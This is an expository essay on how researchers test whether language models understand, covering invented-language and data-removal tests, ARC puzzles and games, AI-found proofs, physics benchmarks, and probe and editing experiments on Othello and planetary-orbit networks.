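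A whole language is harder to learn from a description. In 2023 Garrett Tanzer and colleagues gave models a grammar book, a word list and some translated sentences for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers in western New Guinea and almost no presence on the internet. The best model scored 45.8 out of 100 when translating from English into Kalamang, based on how closely the spelling matched a reference translation. A person who had learned from the same materials scored 57.0. The next year, Google reported that Gemini 1.5, which could take in the whole book at once, translated into Kalamang about as well as that person.

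Seth Aycock and colleagues separated the grammar book's explanations from its example sentences and found that almost all the benefit came from the examples. The models, including Gemini, seem to have learned from the translated sentences much as they learn from text in general. Learning from examples is still learning something new, and many people pick up languages that way, but it isn't evidence that the models could follow a linguist's account of how Kalamang verbs work.

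Kalamang also doesn't help us tell whether a model's words mean anything to it. The book explains the language in English, so the model understands the Kalamang word for "fish" only as well as it understands the English word.

*Testing “True” Language Understanding in LLMs*, a forum post by an engineering student, proposes avoiding this by inventing two languages that cover the same concepts and training a model on both without ever showing it a translation. "Red circle" might be "zix-kol" in one language and "nare-tup" in the other. The student argues that if the model could translate between them, it must have gone from the first language to the concepts and from there to the second.

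With a very small vocabulary, a model can pass the test only by luck. Suppose each language has words for three colours and two shapes, and uses every combination equally often. The model could work out which words are the colours, because there are three of them. But nothing in the text distinguishes red from blue or circles from squares, so there would be 3! × 2! = 12 equally good ways to match the two vocabularies. However much the model understood, it would have to guess, with a 1 in 12 chance of matching every word correctly.

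Richer languages would let the model work out which colour words correspond, because people write about red things differently from blue ones. If "zix" often appears near the words for blood and tomatoes, and "nare" appears near words with a similar pattern of neighbours, the model can match them. But it could succeed by lining up two sets of relations between words, without connecting either to anything outside the text. Commenters on the post point out that researchers have worked on translation without parallel texts, and such systems could translate between English and French fairly well by 2018.

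Success would therefore show that a model had learned how the concepts relate to one another, but that wouldn't persuade anyone who thinks meaning requires a link to the world. Failure would be weak evidence either way unless the researchers had first shown that the text contained enough information to match the words.

### Keeping human talk out of the training text

In 2017, the philosopher Susan Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner proposed removing the answers from the training text. Their test is for consciousness, but the method could apply to understanding. They would keep an AI system from learning how people talk about consciousness, then ask it about ideas they think a conscious being grasps easily from its own experience. An examiner might ask whether it could survive the loss of its body or swap bodies with someone else. The evidence would be stronger if the system raised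 such ideas itself.

The design directly addresses the gaming problem, but the system might not understand the questions. People talk about experience in everyday language, as when they *notice* that the milk is off, *feel* a table wobble or *dream* of moving to Spain. If the researchers remove every sentence like this, they lose most novels, letters and conversations, and are left with something like timetables and engine manuals. A system trained on those might say nothing about its experience either because it has none or because it lacks the words to describe it.

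Examiners could explain the missing words during the test, but explaining what a dream is, for example, would give the system part of what it was supposed to come up with by itself.

David Billy Udell and Eric Schwitzgebel raised a different objection in 2021, which they call the audience problem. The test is meant for people who aren't sure that a machine built so differently from a brain could be conscious, however well it talks. Those people should still have that doubt about a machine that passes the test, since it might produce its answers without experience. Udell and Schwitzgebel still think the test could be useful to people who are less doubtful but not already convinced.

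The audience problem is less serious when understanding means having an ability. If researchers remove a concept from the training text and the model can still work out how to use it, the model has shown the ability they were testing for. Only someone like Searle would still be in the position that Udell and Schwitzgebel describe.

Kanishka Misra and Kyle Mahowald did an experiment like this with grammar in 2024. English normally doesn't allow "a" before a plural, but people say "a beautiful five days". Misra and Mahowald removed sentences with this pattern from a collection of text and trained small models on the rest. The models still learned the pattern better than they learned scrambled versions such as "a five beautiful days". They seem to have learned it partly from related phrases like "a few days", because they did worse when the researchers removed some of those too.

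The related phrases are indirect traces of what the researchers removed. They don't undermine this experiment, because someone who understands grammar would also work out a rare pattern from common ones. The same kind of trace would undermine Schneider and Turner's test, because a system could work out how people talk about the soul from how they talk about dreams and ghosts, without any experience of its own. Researchers therefore have to decide in advance which inferences would count as understanding and which as leaks.

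### Models that stop at a date

A simpler way to restrict the text is by date. In December 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich described Ranke-4B, a family of models each trained from scratch on text from before a cut-off year, such as 1913 or 1929. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested using a cut-off to test whether a system that knows only what people knew before Einstein could come up with relativity.

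If it did, this would be hard to explain as copying. But by the end of 1904, Hendrik Lorentz had published many of the equations of special relativity and Henri Poincaré had stated the principle behind it. A model whose training text included their papers would need to reinterpret what it had read, which is impressive but easier than developing the theory from nothing.

A model's failure to discover relativity would tell us very little, since nearly everyone who understood physics in 1904 also failed to discover it. A fairer test would be to explain something new to the model and see whether it can follow. Training data that ends in 1913 covers football but not the penalty shoot-out, which came in around 1970. An examiner could explain the rules and then ask whether a team that trails by two with one kick left can still win. The answer can't have been in the training data, and anyone can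 check it.

The small amount of training data is a serious limitation. The Zurich models learned from about 80 billion tokens. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on more than 15 trillion, nearly 200 times as many, and there may not be enough surviving text from before 1913 to close the gap. A model trained on so much less text may fail a test because it is weak in general. Training a model from scratch also costs far more than altering a question, and the result applies to the new model, not to the one people use. It can show that learning from text can produce some kind of understanding, but not that a particular answer from ChatGPT came from understanding instead of memory.

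A cutoff date for training data is also harder to enforce than it looks. A library may file a book under 1890 even though the scanned copy is a 1950 edition with a new introduction. Making a model answer questions usually takes further training on example conversations, and these can introduce later knowledge if present-day people or models write them.

The examiner can give the answer away too. A physicist who asks such a model whether two events that are simultaneous for one observer must be simultaneous for everyone has suggested the crucial step towards special relativity. Pfungst solved the equivalent problem by using questioners who didn't know the answer. It is easy to find someone who doesn't know the number on a card, but someone who has never heard of relativity would struggle to ask the right questions or recognise a good reply.

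## Puzzles, games and proofs that need no human reader

A fixed rule can judge some answers without a human examiner. A puzzle has one solution, a game ends in a win or a loss, and a proof checker accepts or rejects a proof. A model can't do better on such tests by sounding right or through a reader's charitable interpretation. It can still succeed by a shortcut, so it matters how it reached its answer.

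### A puzzle of coloured squares

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after some change. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet wanted to measure reasoning with as little help from learned knowledge as possible, so the puzzles assume only ideas he thought were close to innate in people, such as objects, small numbers and simple geometry.

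A language model usually receives the grids as text, with a digit from 0 to 9 for each colour. Here is a small invented puzzle in that form, where 0 is the background:

```
Example 1      Example 2      Test
0 3 3 0        2 2 0 0        0 9 9 0
0 0 0 0        0 0 0 0        0 0 0 0
7 7 0 0        0 0 8 8        0 5 5 0
0 0 0 0        0 0 0 0        0 0 0 0
0 0 4 4        0 6 6 0        1 1 0 0
```

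In the solution to the first example, only the 7s remain and everything else turns to 0. In the second, only the 8s remain. Several rules fit both examples:

| Rule | What remains in the test grid |
|---|---|
| Remove the top and bottom objects | the 5s (right) |
| Empty the first and last rows | the 5s (right) |
| Keep only the highest number | the 9s (wrong) |

Most people would probably think of the first rule. The second works here, but it would fail if the top object were one row lower. The third would hardly occur to someone looking at coloured squares, because red isn't higher than blue. ARC scores only the final grid, so a solver who emptied the rows would get full marks.

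*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) describes how quickly scores rose. The best program in a 2024 competition solved about 54% of the hidden puzzles. Soon afterwards, a preview of OpenAI's o3 solved 76% of another hidden set, or 88% with more computation. People had averaged 64% on a somewhat easier public set. Strong human solvers could score over 97%, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), which introduced a harder version. By spring 2026, the blogger ddxgz was calling the harder version "almost saturated" too.

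### The right answer from the wrong rule

Beger and colleagues, led by Melanie Mitchell, asked whether the models were finding the rules the puzzles were meant to test. They used 480 puzzles from ConceptARC, a simpler set built around 16 concepts such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". Each model had to give the final grid and state the rule in words. The researchers sorted the rules into those the designers intended, those that fitted the examples by accident, and those that didn't fit.

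One puzzle required removing the top and bottom objects, and Claude Sonnet 4 stated that rule. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by the number representing their colour, and removing the first two. This rule fitted all the examples but gave the wrong answer on the test grid. In another puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle. Claude and Gemini instead used a rule about how often each number appeared, and still got the answer right.

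The table gives results for models that could also run Python code. The last column shows how often a model stated the intended rule when given the puzzle as an image, whether or not its grid was right.

| Solver | Right grid, from text | Right grid, from image | Intended rule, from image |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 6.9% | 14.4% |
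| People | not tested | 73.0% | not comparable |

When the puzzles were given as text, about 27% of o3's and Gemini's correct grids came with an accidental or wrong rule, as did about 19% of Claude's. For people, it was about 7%. Another 19% of people's rules for correct grids were missing or too unclear to classify. If all of those had been accidental, people would have done no better than o3, but that seems unlikely.

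When the puzzles were shown as images, all three models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid. They had trouble seeing the puzzle and often got even the size of the grid wrong. An examiner who looked only at the grids would have overrated these models on text and underrated them on images. Visual errors also made up most of the wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam.

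A stated rule is a self-report, so it needs checking too. Beger and colleagues found that the rule matched the model's own grid in over 90% of the cases they examined. That makes the rules much more useful than an unchecked explanation, but different rules can produce the same grid, as the first two in the invented puzzle do. When the researchers ran a sample of puzzles three times, the type of rule stayed the same in all three runs only a little over half the time.

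The comparison with people isn't quite fair, because people saw colours and the models saw digits. A person given rows of digits might also notice that 9 is bigger than 5. Beger and colleagues accept this, and say they are challenging the assumption that a high score on the text version shows humanlike abstraction. Their evidence against that assumption is good, although all three models date from 2025.

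One remedy is to test each rule on more grids. For *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generated 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. The best open model they tested got 63.5% of individual grids right, but every model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. A solver with a 63.5% chance on every grid would get all ten right on only about 1% of puzzles (0.635^10). The model therefore probably had a reliable rule for some puzzles and an unreliable one, or none, for many others. It did best on puzzles about centres and worst on puzzles about counting.

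### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the still grids with 135 small games. Nobody tells the player what the goal is, what the controls do or which objects are dangerous, so the player has to find out by trying things. People can solve all the games. In the spring, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, ddxgz reported.

The newest results are very different. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from the foundation that runs the tests, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. It scored 99.9% when the software also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long histories, and at least 96.7% in that set-up even with its reasoning effort set to zero. Most of its failures in the first set-up were therefore probably failures of memory. A person who remembered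 only their notes after each move would also do badly at a game they understood.

The 99.9% run cost $18,817. It used a hidden set containing only some of the 135 games, so the average cost per game was more than $139. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

A player can sometimes finish a game without understanding it. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes a program that mapped the states it had visited and systematically explored new actions. Without any training, it solved a median of 30 out of 52 levels in an early version of ARC-AGI-3, far more than the language models of the time.

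ARC Prize counts actions as well as wins because exhaustive search wastes many moves, whereas a player who has worked out the rules can go more or less straight to the goal. About 500 members of the public tried the games, and the baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it. At its highest reasoning effort in the second set-up, Astra beat this baseline on 96% of levels and used 51.7% fewer actions on average. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the baseline was originally the second-best human player's action count, which gave too much weight to lucky early choices. Scores from before and after the baseline changed aren't strictly comparable.

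Astra also invented a shorthand for its notes on the games, recording where objects were, which button moved what and the order of the next few steps. In a separate test where it could write code, it built a program for a maze game that compared its predictions with what happened on the screen. Astra wrote these notes to help it play, not to explain itself to an examiner, and a mistake in them could lose the game. They are fairly strong evidence that Astra had a working model of each game, especially as the games were new and it needed so few moves. Altering a note and checking whether the next move changed to match would give better evidence.

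### Theorems nobody had proved

A puzzle's designer already knows the solution, but nobody knows the proof of an open conjecture, so a model that finds one can't have copied it. A programming language called Lean largely solves the problem of checking whether the proof is right. The mathematician or model writes the theorem and its proof as code, and Lean checks that every step follows from earlier steps or accepted axioms. It rejects gaps that an expert reader might miss. The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours* notes that AI systems can also learn to prove theorems with Lean. This training rewards proofs because they work, rather than because they read well.

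It is worth checking whether a model's solution has already been published. Live in the Future recounts that in October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but the model had found existing solutions in published work. In May 2026, an OpenAI model produced a new result by disproving a conjecture that had been open for almost 80 years.

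The conjecture concerns dots on a sheet of paper. If you place *n* dots, how many pairs can be exactly 1 unit apart? A straight row of dots gives *n* − 1 pairs and a square grid gives almost 2*n*. Erdős found that a grid with carefully chosen spacing does slightly better, with a number of pairs that grows like

*n*^(1 + *c* / log log *n*)

where *c* is a constant. The extra part of the exponent shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. Erdős conjectured that it must shrink to zero for every arrangement. The model proved that it needn't, because there are arrangements of more and more dots with at least *n*^(1 + ε) pairs, where ε is a fixed number above zero. In the version that Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, worked out from the model's proof, ε is about 6 × 10^−38. That is absurdly small, but any fixed number above zero refutes the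 conjecture.

The square grid comes from a simple number system, the complex numbers *a* + *bi* where *a* and *b* are whole numbers. The model's proof uses an infinite sequence of larger number systems. Each one gives a grid in many dimensions, with a huge number of steps that have length 1 in every coordinate. The proof then projects the grid onto the plane, where those steps still have length 1. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a Lean version of the proof that is 14,831 lines long and assumes only two older theorems without proving them.

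The local smoothing conjecture, from 1991, holds that a wave can focus very sharply only for a brief time. A proof would also settle the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little space a needle can sweep through while pointing in every direction. Mathematicians settled the three-dimensional case of Kakeya only in 2025, as Quanta Magazine's *‘Once in a Century’ Proof Settles Math’s Kakeya Conjecture* (2025) describes. In October 2026 OpenAI's model proved local smoothing in all dimensions. The Chinese journalist 张 reports in *OpenAI公布数学、计算机和物理学3项新发现* (2026) that the proof relies on a newly constructed equation, and that a Lean version was ready the day after the model found the proof.

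Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person still has to check that the statement means what its author says it means. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the blogger thezvi raises this point about an earlier batch of results. He also quotes Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, who said the company had tried other major problems without success, so we can't tell from the published proofs how often the models fail. That matters to anyone who wants to rely on the models, but it takes little away from a success, since we don't judge mathematicians by the problems they gave up on.

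### Old methods in new combinations

Even when a model proves a theorem that nobody has proved before, it can retrieve parts of the proof from earlier work. Alon and colleagues trace most of the unit distance proof to such work. Mathematicians already knew how to build the series of number systems it uses, and had used them to pack spheres and design codes. A well-known paper by Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh uses a similar method to find suitable numbers inside them. Using ever larger number systems for the unit distance problem was new.

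Henry Yuen's *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* gives a similar account of a proof in his own field. Yuen proved a weaker version of the theorem in 2016. The AI proof starts where his paper left off and overcomes its limitations. He thinks specialists in other fields probably already knew, between them, the techniques it uses.

Unpublished ideas can also reach a model. Two mathematicians had been working on a problem related to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for moving fluids, using their own method before OpenAI announced in September 2026 that its model had solved Navier–Stokes. OpenAI denied using their work but, according to KION, said it "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from the mathematicians' use of its products had helped improve its models. Even with a hint about the method, the model would still have had to find most of the proof.

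Combining known methods sometimes takes very little understanding. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes a search for elliptic curves, a kind of equation, with an unusually high "rank". With the help of AI, people have examined roughly 10^19 curves and raised the record from 29 to 32. All the new curves came from a technique the mathematician Noam Elkies devised in 2006. A fast computer can find such curves by trying enough candidates, without any understanding of why the technique works.

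Nobody can find a long proof by trying steps blindly. If a proof had just 100 steps, with ten reasonable choices at each, there would be 10^100 possible sequences, and Lean would reject nearly all of them. A model has to judge which steps are promising, and that judgment is a large part of what we mean by saying that a mathematician understands a subject. The unit distance model also had to go against expert opinion, since most experts probably believed the conjecture. A system that only continued text as experts would write it would have been more likely to look for a proof than for a counterexample. The model's written reasoning includes the remark "Number fields deserve a closer look", and number fields were the crucial idea.

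Human mathematicians also mostly combine known methods, and nobody takes this as a sign that they don't understand them, so it is a weak objection to say that a model didn't understand the mathematics because it only recombined existing ideas. A better objection is that the models can be poor at explaining what they have done. Yuen calls the reasoning document that OpenAI released "interesting but opaque". Alon and colleagues found part of the unit distance argument needlessly subtle, and Will Sawin later simplified it. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes its manuscripts as "raw research data" that experts still have to turn into understanding. Queloz and Beckmann list both success on hard cases and principled explanation as signs of understanding, and here the evidence of success is much stronger than the evidence of explanation, although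 many human proofs are also clumsy until somebody tidies them up.

### Fifty calculations in physics

A single famous theorem could be a lucky case. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of work with 50 unpublished problems from specialists in fields from fluid flow to black holes. A world expert could solve a typical one in a day or less. The answers are hard to guess, and a program can mark them because they are numbers or expressions.

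GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50, at an average cost of under $3 each. Its score first appeared lower because several correct answers had been marked wrong. When the researchers checked those answers, they found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions. The one problem Astra failed was to find an equation that would produce a given curve, and no other model solved it either. Without web access, Astra solved 46 and wrongly rejected two of the other four as impossible.

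Many of these problems are variations on published work, so they help distinguish copying a method from adapting it. One requires the four-dimensional version of a published calculation about black holes in five dimensions. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, with web access, used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged, while Astra got the right answer. A system that only recalled the literature would make the same mistake as Gemini and GLM, so a high score on problems like this is much better evidence of understanding than one on textbook exercises.

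The researchers ran each test only once, and they can't rule out leaks, because some of the experts had used AI tools to solve their own problems. *PHYRD* (2026), another physics benchmark, points out that a correct number doesn't prove the reasoning behind it was valid. But bad reasoning would rarely lead to 49 correct answers this hard to guess.

Chandra and colleagues call these "turn-the-crank" problems because they require known techniques and not great originality. Physicists also have to build theories, decide which questions are worth asking and turn them into problems they can calculate. In the researchers' experience, models are worse at this. When asked for new problems, they dwell on details that physicists find dull, and when they get stuck, they are slow to switch to an easier but equally interesting question. These are impressions that the researchers haven't measured.

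### Does science need a community?

The sociologist Harry Collins, in *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, thinks something more basic than taste is missing. He accepts that computers can make discoveries in what he calls a closed space, where people have already agreed on the data, the entities and the rules. His examples are chess, mathematical problems and protein folding. A 1980s program called BACON supposedly rediscovered Kepler's laws, but it worked from data that already fitted them, whereas Kepler had to decide what to look for and what counted as a result.

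Collins holds that people make such decisions in groups. No individual controls how English changes, and a newcomer to a science learns its language by spending time with people who speak it. When scientists encounter something unforeseen, they invent new language as a group to describe it. Language models learn from what such groups have written but don't belong to them, so he thinks they can't make a genuine scientific discovery.

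The proofs don't refute Collins, because he already grants success in closed spaces. Chandra and colleagues' remarks about dull questions also fit his account quite well. Collins doesn't rely on consciousness either. He says a perfect mimic would satisfy him, so evidence could overturn his claim.

Collins's argument is weaker as a prediction about what models can never do. Astra coined a notation for games it had never seen, although this was a private shorthand that no community had to agree on. Physicists already discuss ideas and draft papers with models. If researchers adopted a distinction or term that a model had proposed, it would be hard to say that the model had no part in the group's language. Collins could answer that people still decided to adopt it, but that is also true of any term a human newcomer suggests.

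The objection is also more about discovery than understanding. Most people who understand physics, including most physics teachers, never coin a term or change what their field counts as data. A model that can't do what Kepler did may still understand Kepler's laws as well as these people do.

### Concepts without an answer key

A program can check whether one object is inside another on a grid, but no grid puzzle covers other uses of "in", such as being in a hurry, in trouble or in on a joke. Proofs don't cover them either, because a mathematical term means exactly what it is defined to mean. No definition of "rude" or "generous" would let a program mark answers about them. ARC Prize notes that its games, unlike most of life, have fixed rules and goals.

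The results are strong evidence that the best models understand mathematics, physics calculations and small games in the ability sense, since the models succeed on new and difficult cases where sounding right doesn't help. They support understanding in the model sense less directly. They provide almost no evidence either way about the experiential sense, because proving something about waves doesn't require having experienced the sea.

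It is also unclear how far this competence extends to other subjects. A model that proves a theorem about waves might still miss the implied criticism when a manager praises only a colleague's punctuality.

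## Measurements inside the network

How far a model's skill extends depends on how it produces its answers, which a test score shows only indirectly. Researchers can also study this process directly by reading every number a network computes, changing any of them and running the network again, which nobody can do with a brain. This lets them test for understanding in the model sense by checking whether a network represents its subject and whether its answers depend on that representation. Outsiders can't inspect the inside of the leading commercial models, so much of this work uses small or openly available ones.

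### How a probe works

Each layer of a network turns the token it is processing into a list of activations. Suppose researchers want to know whether a model registers that a sentence is about food. They run thousands of sentences through it, half of them about food, and record the activations at one layer. They then train a probe to tell the two groups apart from the activations alone, and test it on new sentences. The simplest kind, a linear probe, calculates

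score = *w* · *x* + *b*

where *x* is the list of activations, *w* is a list of weights, one for each activation, and *b* is a constant. A positive score means "food". If there were only three activations, with *w* = (1, −2, 0.5) and *b* = −1, then *x* = (3, 0.5, 2) would score 3 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 2, which counts as food.

A probe's high accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. Beckmann and Queloz discuss a comparison with climate simulations, where a classifier could find jet streams in the numbers of a simulation that has no variable for them, yet nobody would conclude that the simulation understands jet streams. A probe may also detect something other than what the researchers intended. If all their sentences about politicians are also about politics, a "politician" probe may actually detect politics. And a complex enough probe can compute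 the answer itself from information that the network merely passes along.

Researchers test whether the model uses the information by changing the activations. In the example, subtracting *w* from *x* gives (2, 2.5, 1.5), which scores −3.25 and no longer counts as food. If the model was about to write "soup" and now writes "sofa", that part of its activity affects what it writes. If it still writes "soup", the probe has probably found information the model doesn't use. Concept injection, which researchers use to test self-reports, works the same way.

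Any large disturbance to the network will change what a model writes, so the change counts as evidence only if it is the one the researchers predicted. Such predictions are easiest to check in a subject with strict rules, such as a board game.

### Reading and editing an Othello board

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Every move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves therefore shows where the discs are, but a reader has to work out their current colours.

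In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small network, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves, written as codes like "E3". They gave it no rules or information about a board. After training, its top choice was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before. The network hadn't simply memorised games. When the researchers left out every game that began with one particular move of the four possible openings, its error rate was still only 0.02%.

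Next, they trained probes to read each square as empty, black or white. Linear probes got at least 20% of the squares wrong, which was only a little better than on an untrained network. A more flexible probe got 1.7% wrong. On an untrained network, the same kind of probe got about a quarter wrong, so the low error wasn't due to the probe alone.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found out why the linear probes had done badly. The network represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, not whether it is black. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with 75% for "black", "white" and "empty". A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks some information, since the network may represent it in terms the researchers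 haven't thought of.

Li and colleagues then edited the board partway through a game. They adjusted the activations until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour, then let the network finish its calculation. If the network relied on the board the probe had read, its predictions should now fit the altered board, even though the moves in its input still implied the original one. The table shows the average number of moves the network wrongly included or left out, judged by the altered board. The last two rows are from Nanda and colleagues, who instead added the direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the activations.

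| Edit | Errors without the edit | Errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc, giving a possible position | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Flip a disc, giving an impossible position | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Flip a disc by adding a direction | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc by adding a direction | 2.73 | 0.02 |

The impossible positions are the most convincing evidence. No legal game leads to them, so the network can't have learned what usually comes next. It must have applied something like the rules of Othello to whatever board its activations represented. Beckmann and Queloz retell Li's comparison to a crow. The crow sits outside a window, hears two friends calling out their Othello moves, and starts calling out legal moves of its own. The friends find seeds on its perch, laid out like the board. When they rearrange a few, the crow calls out a move that is legal only in the new arrangement.

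Other networks show the same result. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and found that all of them learned the layout of the board. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu report in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) that even a single-layer network stores information about the board, although their networks used it only in certain layers and at certain stages of the game. But Othello is a tiny world with no hidden information. The experiments show that learning to predict sequences can produce a world model, but they don't show that a chatbot has a model of something as open-ended as an office.

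### Using the same knowledge for a new task

A network could use an internal representation of the board to predict moves and still fail to use it for anything else. We expect a person who understands something to be able to use that knowledge for other purposes. For example, a postman who knows a town from his rounds can work out which streets would be cut off if the bridge closed.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, test for this by retraining a network on small new tasks and seeing how it generalises. They call their method an inductive bias probe, though it doesn't read activations. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to prefer some generalisations over others when the examples allow several.

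In each task, the right answer depends only on the state of the world, such as the position on the board. The method gives two scores:

- Same state, same prediction: the probability that the retrained network gives the same answer to two inputs that lead to the same state.
- Different state, different prediction: 1 minus the probability that it gives the same answer to two inputs that lead to different states.

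Suppose there are four lists of Othello moves. A and B reach one position by different routes, while C and D both reach another. In the new task, the first position is worth 1 and the second 0. After some retraining on other examples, three imaginary networks answer like this:

| Network | A | B | C | D | Same position, same answer | Different position, different answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
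| Goes by the position | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 of 2 pairs | 4 of 4 pairs |
| Goes by something else | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 4 |
| Always answers 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 4 |

The last network shows why both scores are necessary. In the real Othello test, the researchers assigned 0s and 1s to positions at random, repeated the retraining with 100 small sets of examples and averaged the results. Because two positions often get the same label by chance, the researchers rescaled the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

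Vafa and colleagues also studied planets. They trained a network on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly, even in systems it hadn't seen. They then retrained it to predict the gravitational force on a planet, which by Newton's law is

*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the two bodies, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. A planet's mass hardly affects its orbit, so nobody could work out the force from the orbit alone. The researchers therefore included two true force values from each test system in the retraining, which left only the effect of distance to work out. Finally, they used a program to search for a formula that fitted the network's predictions. It found a different wrong formula for each of five samples. One was

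*F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19 *m*₁))

This formula doesn't include distance, so under it the Sun would pull on the Earth just as hard from the other side of the galaxy.

The five formulas mainly show that the network's predictions were erratic, not that the network had learned a law of cosines. The search program returns an odd formula whenever the predictions are erratic. The program itself worked, since it recovered Newton's law every time from the predictions of a simple method that was given the true state of each system.

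Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the path of a planet and a few force values, without saying that the values were forces, and asked them to predict the remaining values. Most of the predictions were poor. These models can state Newton's law, so they apparently failed to recognise that it applied. However, the trial covered only five solar systems, and the models date from 2025.

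The Othello results were also discouraging. The table gives the scores for a transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

| | Same board, same answer | Different board, different answer |
|---|---|---|
| Not trained on Othello | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Trained on Othello | 0.70 | 0.62 |

Training on Othello didn't make the network more likely to generalise according to the board, and it made the network worse at telling boards apart. The trained network was especially likely to confuse boards that allow the same next moves, scoring 0.46 on those pairs and 0.63 on pairs with different legal moves. This makes sense because a network trained only to predict legal moves doesn't need to distinguish between boards that allow the same ones.

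Other results from the same study are much more favourable. When Vafa and colleagues retrained the transformer to predict which colour had more discs, it was right 96% of the time if it had first learned Othello and 75% if it hadn't. Its accuracy in predicting whether black had more discs in the top or bottom half of the board was 97% with Othello training and 86% without. Learning Othello probably wouldn't have helped so much with counting discs unless the network had learned something about where they were.

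The scores and the editing experiments may therefore both be right. A network can represent the squares well enough to find legal moves without basing its answers on the whole board in a new task with arbitrary labels. The probe results are also consistent with this. If a probe reads each square correctly 99.6% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets the whole board right only about 77% of the time (0.996^64).

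### Recovering Newton's law

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) investigated why the network had failed with the planets. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each with its own code, so the network had to learn from scratch that neighbouring codes stood for neighbouring places. It had learned this only roughly, and without accurate positions it couldn't calculate distances or forces.

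Liu and colleagues gave their own networks ordinary numbers instead. Vafa and colleagues had found that this worked less well, probably because small errors built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. Adding noise to the positions during training largely fixed the problem. Liu and colleagues then varied how many past positions the network could see, and used linear probes to look for forces and for the dimensions of the orbit. The table shows how well the probes could read each quantity from the activations, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

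| Positions visible | Gravitational force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

A little physics explains the difference. Over a short time step Δ*t*,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (Δ*t*)²

A network given just two positions lacks only the acceleration, so it has to calculate that quantity, which is proportional to the force. With 100 positions, a network can instead fit an ellipse and follow it to the next position, much as Kepler did.

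This shows that an ordinary transformer can come to represent Newtonian forces, but it doesn't fully answer Vafa and colleagues. Liu and colleagues didn't retrain their networks on a new task, so we don't know whether the Newtonian one would have passed the test that the earlier network failed. They also made the problem easier by giving every star the same mass, and they limited the network to two positions because they knew that Newton's law needs only two. Nobody would have that knowledge when looking for an undiscovered law.

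Both groups agree that accurate prediction isn't enough. They disagree about how much help a general-purpose network needs to find the deeper law, and the answer depends heavily on which law counts as the right one. Kepler's ellipses are real regularities, and the network that used them made better long-range predictions than the Newtonian one because noise affected it less. Training a network only to predict orbits doesn't favor Newton's law, which we prefer because it also covers tides and falling apples. This is a problem for Sutskever's argument that very good prediction requires a model of whatever produced the data, since a description of the orbits' shape predicted better here than a model of the force behind them.

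### Concepts, facts and principles

Vafa et al. and Liu et al. each tested for world models they had chosen in advance. Beckmann and Queloz take a broader view and match each of their three levels of understanding (concepts, facts and principles) with mechanisms researchers have found.

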